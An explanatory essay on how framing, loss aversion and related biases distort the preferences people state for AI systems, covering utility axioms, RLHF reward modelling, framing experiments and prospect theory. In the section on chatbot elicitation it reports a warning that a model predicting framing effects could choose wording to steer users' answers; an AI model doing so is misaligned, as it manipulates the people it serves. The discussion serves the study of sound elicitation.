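# How framing, availability, loss aversion and authority bias distort the goals and utilities people state for AI systems

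## What it takes to state a goal or a utility

Preference elicitation means getting people to reveal what they value, whether by a choice, a rating, a stated price or a written goal. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on it because a system meant to pursue what people want needs some statement of those wants. Psychologists and economists have documented many cognitive biases, which are systematic and predictable departures of judgment or choice from a stated standard. Four of them can make stated goals unreliable. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently between the same options because the wording has changed. Availability is the habit of judging how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Authority bias is the tendency to give a source's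 view more weight than the source's evidence or competence warrants, because of its status.

A commuter who lets an AI assistant pick her driving route has to tell it how to trade money against time and against the risk of arriving late. If the assistant first shows her pairs of routes that differ only in cost and minutes, her choices might imply that saving an hour of travel is worth £10 to her. If it then shows her pairs that also differ in reliability, her choices might imply £16. The assistant later finds a route that costs £6.50 more than her usual one, saves half an hour and is otherwise the same. That half hour is worth £5 at the first rate and £8 at the second, so the assistant should choose the new route only if it uses the second rate.

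The commuter and her £10 are invented, but the size of the gap comes from real data. In *A critical appraisal of the use of simple time-money trade-offs*, Hess, Daly and Börjesson (2020) used a British national survey in which the same travellers answered both kinds of question, with five choices of each. Car commuters valued travel time 1.60 times as highly when reliability was part of the choice, bus commuters 1.47 times and rail commuters 1.24 times. For other public transport the figure was 1.12, too close to 1 to count as a difference. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording, because mentioning reliability also adds information. Hess and colleagues suggest that people who see only cost and time may assume the faster journey is less reliable, in which case they are answering a different question from the one asked.

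Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, avoided that problem by keeping the facts fixed. Swedish adults read about two cancer treatments. One cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients during treatment, while the other killed nobody and had its cost left blank. Participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the same treatments, with their own figure filled in. If that figure had made the treatments equally attractive, the choices should have split roughly evenly, yet 90% chose the safer one. In a second scenario, with paralysis as the risk, 94% did. Among experts in health-care priorities, the shares were 81% and 86%. However, the researchers excluded anyone who had not priced the safer treatment above the riskier one, which left 660 of 1,217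 people in the cancer scenario. Also, a person who really is indifferent loses nothing by choosing the safer treatment.

Designers of AI planners already ask for preferences in different forms. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a trip-planning agent may ask which direction a user prefers on a single attribute, or how important that attribute is, but may not ask for a numerical cutoff or a trade-off between attributes. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimates such a trade-off from a short profile of a traveller, as the number of Swiss francs he would pay to save an hour.

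### Utility functions and the four axioms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes, and preferred gambles over outcomes, score higher. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent, so "I can't compare these" is not an allowed answer. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which a person whose preferences run in a circle pays a little for each swap and ends up with her original option and less money.

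Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middling one for sure. This rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them is small enough to accept.

Independence requires that swapping a better prize into an otherwise identical gamble makes the gamble better. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman give the example that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "B if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing", because both gambles pay nothing if it stays dry. Independence is the most criticized of the four axioms, and Tversky and Kahneman note that several theorists abandoned it in response to well-known counterexamples.

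If all four conditions hold, the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The theorem also supplies a way of finding the numbers, the standard gamble. Say the commuter has a meeting, and three things can happen: she arrives on time, she arrives half an hour late, or she misses the meeting altogether. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then offer her a choice between being half an hour late for certain and a gamble in which she arrives on time with probability p and otherwise misses the meeting. With p at 0.99 she takes the gamble, and with p at 0.5 she refuses it. Somewhere in between she stops caring which she gets. If that point is p = 0.9, then

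u(late) = 0.9 × u(on time) + 0.1 × u(missed) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. Independence lets the assistant apply the 0.9 to gambles she has never seen. If a fast road has a 5% chance of a closure that would make her miss the meeting, and a slow road would make her half an hour late, the assistant values the fast road at 0.95 and the slow one at 0.9, so it takes the fast one. With a 15% chance of closure, it would take the slow one. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and 0 and 100 would serve as well. The ratio between differences is what matters, and for this commuter it means that arriving late is a tenth as bad as missing the meeting.

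### What elicitation presupposes

All of this assumes that the 0.9 reflects the commuter's preferences and not the wording of the question. If the assistant had described the gamble as a 10% chance of missing the meeting instead of a 90% chance of making it, she should have stopped at the same point. Preferences must not change when the same options are described differently, a requirement economists call description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman observe that theorists rarely state it as an axiom. Theorists instead assume it, without saying so, when they decide what counts as an option.

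Procedure invariance is the matching requirement for methods. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2012, first published in 1990) defines it as the requirement that strategically equivalent methods of elicitation yield the same order of preference. Measurements of weight meet this requirement, since a pan balance that compares two stones directly and a sliding scale that measures each separately will show the same stone to be heavier. According to Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, preferences that lack either kind of invariance cannot be represented as the maximisation of utility.

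The highway-safety problem that Slovic reports shows what a failure looks like in numbers. Programme X would leave 500 casualties a year on Israeli roads and cost $55 million. Programme Y would leave 570 and cost $12 million. Asked to choose, 67% of respondents took X. It costs $43 million more and spares 70 people, so choosing it implies that avoiding one casualty is worth at least about $614,000. Other groups saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for X. Tie-breaking cannot explain this, because the other 96% had put the balance point somewhere else. A planner who needs a price per casualty gets one above $614,000 from most people by the first method and one below it from nearly everybody by the second. (Preference reversals, in which people choose one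 gamble but put a higher price on another, are the best-known failure of the same kind.)

### How goals reach an AI system

A developer can write the objective by hand, for example as a formula that awards points for reaching a destination and deducts them for delay. Users and developers can write instructions or principles in ordinary language. People can also compare two outputs or rate one, or the system can infer their goals from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating nearly all of these as choices from a set of options. The system uses the chosen option as evidence about what the person values, given the options they passed over.

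| Route | What the person does | Options the system supposes she passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written objective | Writes a formula for the reward | Other formulas, judged by the behaviour each would produce |
| Written instruction | Says what she wants | Other things she could have said |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks one of two outputs | The other output |
| Approval or disapproval | Rewards or punishes the behaviour | The opposite verdict, with the behaviour she had expected as the yardstick |
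| Demonstration | Does the task herself | Every other way of doing it |
| Switching off | Stops the system | Leaving it to carry on |

The comparison is the only row in which the person sees both options. In the other rows, the system or its designer has to guess the alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. If a demonstrator never thought of the better route, the system may conclude that she disliked it. On their account, even the hand-written formula is only evidence of what its writer wanted.

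### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Comparisons became the standard raw material for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure has three steps.

1. A model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators, whom the developer pays to judge outputs, mark which answer is better.
2. The developer fits a reward model to those judgments. This is a second model that gives any answer a single number, fitted so that the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
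3. The developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The bridge between the first step and the second is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. For answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)])).

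The rationality parameter β describes how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. If r(A) = 2, r(B) = 1 and β = 1, annotators should pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 3 the probability of picking A is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as β grows without limit. Jeon and colleagues derive the general form of this rule by assuming that a person settles for an option within some distance of the best. The more reward she is willing to give up, the lower her β.

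Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. A 73–27 split implies that β times the difference in reward is about 1, but it doesn't determine either value separately. A difference of 1 with β = 1 produces the same data as a difference of one third with β = 3, so in practice developers set β to 1 and fit only the rewards. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, uses this version of the formula.

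Lambert traces the justification for using a single reward number to von Neumann and Morgenstern, then argues that essentially none of their conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the material is complex. They also have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one. The fitting procedure doesn't flag any of these problems. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 73 to 27. No set of rewards can reproduce that cycle, but the procedure still returns a reward for each answer. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

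### Noise, bias, disagreement and change of mind

When two answers differ, the difference can have quite separate causes, and they call for different remedies.

Averaging many answers reduces random error, or noise, but does not remove bias, which shifts answers in one direction. Suppose an hour really is worth £10 to the commuter, and her answers to one kind of question typically miss by £4, too high as often as too low. The average of 16 answers will typically be off by about £1, and the average of 1,600 by about 10p. But if the question itself adds £6 to every answer, 1,600 answers will average £16, give or take 10p, which is precise but wrong. Tversky and Kahneman made this distinction central to their case against treating the theory of rational choice as a description of behaviour. They argued that the departures they had found were "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

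Calling an answer biased requires a standard to compare it with, though, and often there isn't one. When one question yields £10 and another £16, the answers can't both be right about the same thing, but the data don't show which is wrong. The parameter β doesn't help, because it measures how often people make mistakes and assumes those mistakes are random noise around the true difference in reward. The formula has no term for systematic bias, so any such bias ends up in the estimate of the reward itself.

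Disagreement between people is distinct from noise and bias. One commuter may consistently value their time at £8 an hour and another at £20, and the average of £14 describes neither. The British travel survey asked the same respondents questions in both formats so that differences between people would not be mistaken for differences between questions. Ordinary reward modelling pools annotators' choices, so it can't distinguish disagreement from noise. A 73–27 split produces the same rewards whether every annotator wavers between A and B or 73% always choose A and 27% always choose B.

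People also change their minds, often for good reasons. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents and found that preferences emerged and changed during planning. The agents drew out these preferences with questions and checked anything ambiguous, whereas the AI tools tended to produce an itinerary too early. The sample is small, and the travellers tried the tools in the summer of 2024, so the findings about the tools may well be dated, though the finding that people's preferences change is less likely to be. A system that averages a traveller's first and last answers wrongly treats what she learned in between as error.

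### Reported answers and optimised answers

A biased answer does limited harm in a survey report. A reader who sees that commuters value an hour at £16, when the right figure is £10, can discount the answer if she knows how the researchers asked. An assistant that acts on the figure searches for options that score well, including every option that scores well only because the figure is wrong. If it is offered a way to save an hour for £15.50, it counts a gain of 50 pence, but at the right figure the commuter loses £5.50. The assistant will accept every such offer priced between £10 and £16 an hour, and it will find more of them as it searches through more offers. Governments in northern Europe already face a version of this problem because they use survey values of travel time in the cost-benefit analysis of transport schemes.

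Noise also does damage under optimisation, because the top scorer among a thousand candidates is likely to have a score inflated by chance. Collecting more judgments of the same kind reduces this error but not a bias the annotators share, and Lambert describes such biases as exactly what over-optimisation amplifies into a model's behaviour. The usual check does little to catch them. Developers test a reward model by how well it predicts annotators' choices on new pairs, so if those annotators share a bias, a reward model that has learned it will score better than one that has not.

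## Framing effects

Every question has to be worded somehow, so framing is hard to keep out of elicitation. Researchers usually test for a framing effect by randomly splitting people into two groups, describing the same options differently to each group and comparing the answers. If people's preferences didn't depend on how the options were described, a requirement called description invariance, the two groups' answers would differ only by chance.

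### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Two groups of students had to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble, and each group read a different description of these options.

| Group | Certain outcome | Gamble |
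|---|---|---|
| Gain wording, 152 students | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Loss wording, 155 students | 400 people will die (22% chose this) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same two programmes. Each programme leaves 200 people alive on average, and either choice is compatible with expected utility. If the survival of all 600 has a utility of 1 and the survival of nobody has a utility of 0, choosing the certain outcome implies a utility of at least one third for 200 survivors, and choosing the gamble implies at most one third. The majority's choice implied a utility above one third under one wording and below it under the other, but a person with a definite preference can't hold both.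 Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to a value function that flattens as gains or losses grow, so that 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600.

Medical training doesn't remove the effect. In 1982 McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked 424 physicians, along with patients and graduate students, to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. With surgery, 10 patients in 100 die during the operation or soon after it, but 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, nobody dies during treatment, but only 22 are alive after five years. Some participants read how many patients were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died. Both versions gave the same information, since the two figures add up to 100 at every stage. Yet among physicians who knew which treatment was which, 16% chose radiation after reading the survival figures and 50% after reading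 the mortality figures.

### Kinds of framing, and what does not count

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) divides framing effects into three kinds because researchers had been treating different phenomena as one.

Risky-choice framing changes how willing people are to gamble, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms, which changes how people rate it. People tend to like ground beef better when it is labeled 80% lean than when it is labeled 20% fat. An annotator might likewise think better of a medical chatbot when told that it answers 90% of questions correctly than when told that it gets 10% wrong. Goal framing tries to change what people do by describing either the benefit of doing something or what they could lose by not doing it. A software company can tell its customers that their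 files will be safe if they back them up, or that they may lose their files if they don't.

The evidence for the three kinds of framing is uneven. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls the evidence for risky-choice framing strong and consistent. He finds little evidence from meta-analyses for attribute framing, though most of it is positive. One meta-analysis of food labels found a large effect on people's attitudes to the food (0.82 standard deviations) but almost none on their intentions (0.05). If that pattern holds elsewhere, framing is a problem for developers who collect ratings, because a rating is closer to an attitude than to an intention. Goal framing has the weakest support, with effects of around 0.10 standard deviations in meta-analyses of persuasive messages.

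Several things resemble framing but don't violate description invariance. Someone who changes her answer after hearing a new argument has been persuaded. In an order effect, only the sequence of the descriptions changes, as when annotators favour whichever of two answers they read first. A new wording can also add facts, so that it no longer describes the same options. The British travel survey had this problem because its longer questions included information about reliability.

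Much of what is called framing is a change of emphasis. A politician can present help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending, and each description draws attention to something true that the other leaves out. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing studies published between 1997 and 2007, in which about 60% changed the emphasis and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions. Findings from the emphasis studies don't show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even when you know they describe the same act. His example is Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. Kühberger replies that this defence is hard to extend to cases like describing a project as having a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance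 of failure.

As a rough test, two descriptions are equivalent if a reader could derive each from the other by arithmetic alone. The two versions of the disease problem seem to pass, though critics have disputed this.

### How large the effect is, and what shrinks it

In his first meta-analysis, in 1998, Kühberger pooled more than 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found an average difference between wordings of 0.31 standard deviations. He and Steiger did another meta-analysis in 2018, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated the difference at 0.52, although such corrections normally lower an estimate. Kühberger concludes that framing research has no publication bias, but notes that the correction methods are disputed.

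The Many Labs project of 2014 is better evidence on this point. Dozens of laboratories ran the disease problem, and pooling all their results gave an effect size of 0.60. A later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size, and few findings in psychology have held up this well.

The effect is smaller than the original experiment suggested. In that experiment, the share of students choosing the certain outcome fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from gains to losses. Across more than 40 studies of similar problems, it fell by 22 points, from 63% to 41%. Most participants see only one wording, so these figures don't show how many individuals would switch. If the two groups are otherwise alike, between 22% and 59% of people would take the certain outcome under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

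In 2022, DeKay and colleagues tested, among other things, whether the wording sways only people who are indifferent between the two programmes, which save the same number of people on average. In some versions, they gave one option a better average outcome. They also varied the stakes (human lives, money, animals, crops), the numbers, the probabilities, the order and the layout. The difference between wordings was about 26 points overall and held up across nearly all the variations.

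Giving both descriptions at once reliably removes the effect. When Druckman described the certain outcome as 200 people saved and 400 dead, the difference between wordings disappeared. Deliberation reduces the effect, and time pressure tends to increase it. Experience reduces attribute framing, and people who have tasted a product care less about its label. Kühberger finds no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, and he considers the influence of numeracy small. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, did find that highly numerate people chose almost entirely according to how attractive they had rated each option, whereas wording had a large effect on less numerate people's choices beyond those ratings. A developer could screen annotators for numeracy, but there is little reason to expect that to solve the problem.

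### Are the two descriptions really equivalent?

The most serious objection is that participants in the disease problem may have understood the two wordings as describing different programmes. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, just as someone with £12 can truthfully say that she has £10. If this reader expects 250 survivors, the certain programme is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If she also reads "400 people will die" as at least 400 and expects 450 deaths, the certain programme saves only 150 and the gamble is better. She would then choose differently under the two wordings while maximising expected survivors both times.

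Mandel tested this reading in 2014. The framing effect vanished when he wrote that exactly 200 people would be saved or that exactly 400 would die, and it came back when he replaced "exactly" with "at least". In another experiment, he asked participants how they had understood the ordinary wording. Most had read the numbers as minimums, and they accounted for much of the effect.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied in 2016 with an experiment in which they told participants that the missing part of each option was the remainder, so that saving 200 of 600 meant that 400 would die. They used worked examples and quizzes to make sure that participants understood. Participants who read the options this way still showed a robust framing effect. Adding "at least" to a description can change how people read it, but wording can affect people even when they read the description correctly.

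*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* is the broadest test so far. The researchers wrote nine descriptions for each frame, using positive information, negative information or both, and compared all 81 pairings in samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern grew, disappeared or reversed depending on the pairing, but a considerable framing effect remained across the whole balanced set. Comparing a description of survivors with a description of deaths therefore explains part of the classic result, as the critics said, but not all of it.

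This also makes Druckman's result harder to interpret. Stating both the 200 and the 400 removes the ambiguity but also shows every participant both frames, so the effect could have vanished for either reason. Kühberger leaves the question open. Mandel's use of "exactly" is a cleaner test because it fixes the number without mentioning the other outcome.

Sher and McKenzie argued that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can carry information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that the glass was fuller before. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive may be hinting that this is a good rate, and a patient can rationally act on that hint. In an experiment, the wording carries no such information because the researcher assigned it at random, but the participants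 have no way of knowing that.

Neither objection easily explains the results when the same people answer both versions. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that the inconsistency persists even when people answer the two versions within minutes. Respondents shown their conflicting answers were puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted to avoid risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to gamble when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Someone who had read "200" as "at least 200" could have resolved the conflict by saying so.

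Kühberger concludes that framing effects reflect a generally sensible way of dealing with language, and that researchers have been too quick to call people irrational. He may be right, but a respondent can reason well and still leave a developer with the wrong utility function. If she was thinking of 250 survivors, the developer will record her utility for 250 as her utility for 200. If she took the wording as a hint, her answer partly reflects her guess about what the developer recommends.

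### When a chatbot asks the question

Most framing experiments use written questionnaires, whereas AI systems increasingly ask people about their preferences in conversation. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,648 people in which a chatbot posed the choices. Of these, 548 took part in the framing experiments and 1,100 in experiments on status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what is already in place.

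Before the choice, the chatbot asked participants about their preferences on an unrelated subject. Half of them answered easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The other half had to compare musicians, apartments or banking services. Each option was described relative to the previous ones (twice as many shows as the first artist, half the pay), and participants then had to remember the details of the last one. This second group reported much higher mental demand.

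The chatbot then gave each participant one of three framing problems, in one of two wordings. In the risky-choice problem, 100 people are trapped in a tunnel, and the participant chooses between a rescue plan that saves 25 for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The other wording gives the number who will die, 75, instead of the number saved. The attribute problem offers a nearer restaurant with six stars out of ten and a farther one with seven, with the bus distances in either miles or minutes. The goal problem asks whether the participant would take a car or public transport, with or without a note about carbon emissions.

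| Problem | After an easy conversation | After a demanding conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice (tunnel) | h = 0.21, p = 0.392 | h = 0.73, p = 0.001 |
| Attribute (restaurant) | h = 0.29, p = 0.158 | h = 0.14, p = 0.549 |
| Goal (transport) | h = 0.23, p = 0.388 | h = 0.57, p = 0.014 |

Cohen's h measures the distance between two percentages. Near the middle of the scale, an h of 0.2 corresponds to a shift from 45% to 55%, and an h of 0.73 to a shift from 32% to 68%. Pilli and Nallur conclude that framing effects persist in conversation and that demanding conversations strengthen them.

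The transport problem calls for more caution. It isn't a framing effect in the strict sense, because only one group read the note about emissions, and participants who chose public transport after reading it had responded to new information. Some of that information was false. According to the note, switching from a 20-mile commute by car saves about 9 kg of carbon dioxide a day, "or more than 21,700 kg per year", but 9 kg a day comes to less than 3,300 kg a year.

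The other reason is that the published 95% confidence intervals appear to be about half as wide as they should be. Dividing 548 people among three problems and four conditions leaves about 46 in each group. With groups of that size, the 95% interval for the tunnel problem after a demanding conversation should run from roughly 0.3 to 1.1, but the published one runs from 0.52 to 0.94. The published widths match one standard error on either side, which would also explain why two of the intervals exclude zero although their p-values are 0.158 and 0.388. With the wider intervals, the difference between easy and demanding conversations just misses the usual threshold for significance in the tunnel problem (p is about 0.07) and is far from it in the transport problem.

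So the study supplies one clear case of framing in conversation, the tunnel problem after a demanding exchange. The weak result after an easy exchange doesn't show that framing was absent there, because its interval stretches from about −0.2 to 0.6 and so just reaches the effect found in Many Labs. The idea that tired people are easier to frame remains plausible, and it matters for design, since the demanding conversation was itself an exercise in preference elicitation. An assistant that puts its hardest trade-off questions at the end of a long interview may be asking them at the worst time. (The status quo experiments gave clearer results. Two of the three problems showed the bias after both kinds of conversation, and the difficulty of the conversation made no difference.)

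Pilli and Nallur also gave language models the transcripts and asked them to predict what each participant would choose. Accuracy was mixed, but GPT-4 family models reproduced the group's overall pattern of bias. Pilli and Nallur warn that a system with this ability could use it to exploit people as well as to protect them. An assistant that can predict how wording affects people's answers could choose wording that steers them toward a particular answer.

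### Question wording in human feedback

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF, in which annotators compare model outputs, is best understood as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or collapse them into a single verdict. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several respects, including construct validity (whether an item measures what it is supposed to measure). They base this on OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, and conclude that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to evaluate deployed systems properly.

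If RLHF is a survey, the instructions to annotators are part of the question wording. "Mark the better answer" and "mark the worse answer" collect the same information when there are only two answers. A rating of 30 out of 100 for harmfulness should correspond to a rating of 70 for harmlessness. Survey researchers would test such alternatives before the main data collection. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) lists question wording and response options among the topics in survey research relevant to labelling.

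Direct experiments are scarce, and most vary something other than the frame. In a study published in 2023, Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a tool for labelling hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The versions divided up and ordered the questions differently. The share of tweets labelled as hateful or offensive differed between versions, and so did the performance of models trained on the labels. The experiment shows that the tool's design affects the labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of equivalent wordings.

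*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) varies the instructions given to people judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some participants received instructions that were irrelevant to the task or described a different one, such as spotting paraphrases. Some people took the instructions literally, others interpreted them loosely, and others revised their interpretation as they went. Those told to look for paraphrases quickly changed their interpretation once they saw feedback that didn't fit it. Such feedback partly protects against bad wording, but it requires correct answers, which don't exist for questions about which output somebody prefers.

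In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues made small changes to the surface wording of prompts from two existing datasets and asked participants to rate them. About 13% gave inconsistent scores to prompts with the same meaning, and Ghafouri and colleagues report similar inconsistencies in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They acknowledge that the survey was small and not a controlled experiment. It also needs a baseline, because some people give different scores to an identical prompt when they see it twice, so rewording may not explain all of the 13%. Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't avoid the problem, since in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rearranging the clauses of a prompt moved a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points.

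A developer could measure the framing effect in RLHF by randomly assigning annotators to two equivalent wordings of the same preference question, training a reward model on each set of answers, and comparing the behaviour of the resulting systems. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown. The figures from the disease problem are only a guide to what it might be when annotators judge risky options.

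### One goal, two policies

A power company wants an AI system to manage its grid during storms. A typical storm puts 600 homes at risk of losing power. The system can cut off 400 of them, which guarantees power to the other 200. Or it can try to keep the whole network running, with a one-third chance that all 600 keep their power and a two-thirds chance that all 600 lose it.

If the company wrote its objective as a formula, the wording wouldn't matter. Maximising the number of homes with power and minimising the number without it lead to the same action, because the two always add up to 600. But the company also wants to know how much risk is acceptable, so it asks its managers which option they would choose. One version of the questionnaire describes the options by how many homes keep power, and the other by how many lose it.

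Suppose that the managers respond like the average participant in studies of the disease problem. Under the first version 63% choose the certain outcome, and under the second 41% do. The Bradley–Terry model, with β set to 1, turns these shares into differences in reward between the certain outcome and the gamble:

- counting homes with power: ln(0.63/0.37) = +0.53
- counting homes without power: ln(0.41/0.59) = −0.36

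A system trained to maximise reward always picks the option that scores higher. With the first questionnaire it cuts off 400 homes in every storm, and with the second it gambles in every storm, so a 22-point difference among the managers becomes a complete reversal in the system's behaviour. Over 30 such storms the average number of homes with power is the same, but the gambling system blacks out the whole area about 20 times and the cautious one never does.

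The error also affects decisions about storms that the managers never considered. Let the utility of keeping all 600 homes supplied be 1, the utility of keeping none be 0, and the utility of keeping 200 be x. The certain outcome is better than the gamble by x − 1/3. The answers alone don't determine β, so assume it is 5 on this scale. The first questionnaire gives x = 1/3 + 0.53/5, or about 0.44, and the second gives x = 1/3 − 0.36/5, or about 0.26. The system should gamble whenever the chance of saving the whole network is greater than x, so the two versions choose differently in every storm where that chance is between 26% and 44%. At 40%, the cautious system keeps a certain 200 homes supplied instead of taking a gamble that would keep 240 supplied on average. At 30%, the other system takes a gamble that averages 180 homes instead of the certain 200.

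## Loss aversion and reference points

In the disease problem, the two wordings suggest different baselines. "200 people will be saved" suggests a baseline in which everybody dies, so the programme looks like a gain. "400 people will die" suggests a baseline in which everybody is still alive, so the same programme looks like a loss. The baseline from which a person counts gains and losses is her reference point. It is the central idea of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles, rather than how they should.

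### The value function

Expected utility theory usually assigns a number to where a person ends up, such as her total wealth. Prospect theory assigns a number to the change, x, from her reference point. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the function this form, with parameters estimated from experiments:

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is less than zero

A salary of £32,000 is a gain of £2,000 to someone who earned £30,000 last year, and a loss of £2,000 to someone whose employer had promised her £34,000. The formula doesn't determine which baseline a person will use, so a researcher has to assume one.

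The exponent of 0.88 means that people are less sensitive to each extra pound the further they are from the reference point. A gain of £100 has a value of about 57.5 and a gain of £200 about 105.9, only 1.84 times as much. The same applies to losses, so the second £100 lost hurts less than the first. This makes people cautious when they stand to gain and willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

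The 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, λ, which is how many times more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. At λ = 1 the two weigh the same, and a person with a λ below 1 is loss tolerant. With Tversky and Kahneman's figure, losing £100 has a value of about −129.5. Someone with this value function who took the odds at face value would risk £100 on a coin toss only if she could win at least £251. (Prospect theory adds that people don't take odds at face value. They tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.)

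Researchers in finance still use a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 in simulations, although the evidence behind it is thin. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that the figure is the median from 25 graduate students making hypothetical choices, and that Tversky and Kahneman reported it without any measure of spread.

Researchers can estimate λ only from gambles that mix gains with losses, because in a gamble with only losses λ multiplies every term and cancels out. If they allow gains and losses to have different exponents, λ also depends on the unit of money. For example, someone with exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and a λ of 2 when amounts are in pounds, has a λ of 1.26 when they are in pence.

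### Risk aversion, the endowment effect and status quo bias

Risk aversion is a preference for a certain amount over a gamble that pays the same on average, whether or not the gamble involves a possible loss. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) show that it can occur without loss aversion. They offered a representative sample of 1,000 US adults a choice between $5.90 for certain and a coin toss for $15 or nothing. Only 39% chose the coin toss, though it was worth $7.50 on average. They also offered a coin toss that would win $10 or lose $12, and 60% accepted it, though it loses a dollar on average.

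The endowment effect is the finding that people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Loss aversion would explain both this and status quo bias, since giving something up is a loss, and the drawbacks of a change weigh more than its advantages. But Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, lists several rival explanations for both effects, including inertia. For example, someone who won't bother to swap one £1 coin for another is sticking with the status quo even though she would lose nothing by swapping.

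Chapman and colleagues found that most people in their samples showed an endowment effect, but its size did not correlate with any of their measures of loss aversion. This counts against the view that a single trait underlies all these effects.

### The mug experiments

The best-known evidence for the endowment effect comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, who in 1990 gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class at Cornell University and let the owners sell them to the rest. The mugs went to students at random, so about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered no more than $2.75. The students had already traded tokens with a fixed cash value in roughly the expected numbers, so they understood how the market worked.

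A later experiment in the series added a group of choosers, who had no mug and chose between receiving a mug and receiving money at each of a range of prices. Owners and choosers faced the same two outcomes, going home with a mug or with cash. The median owner valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

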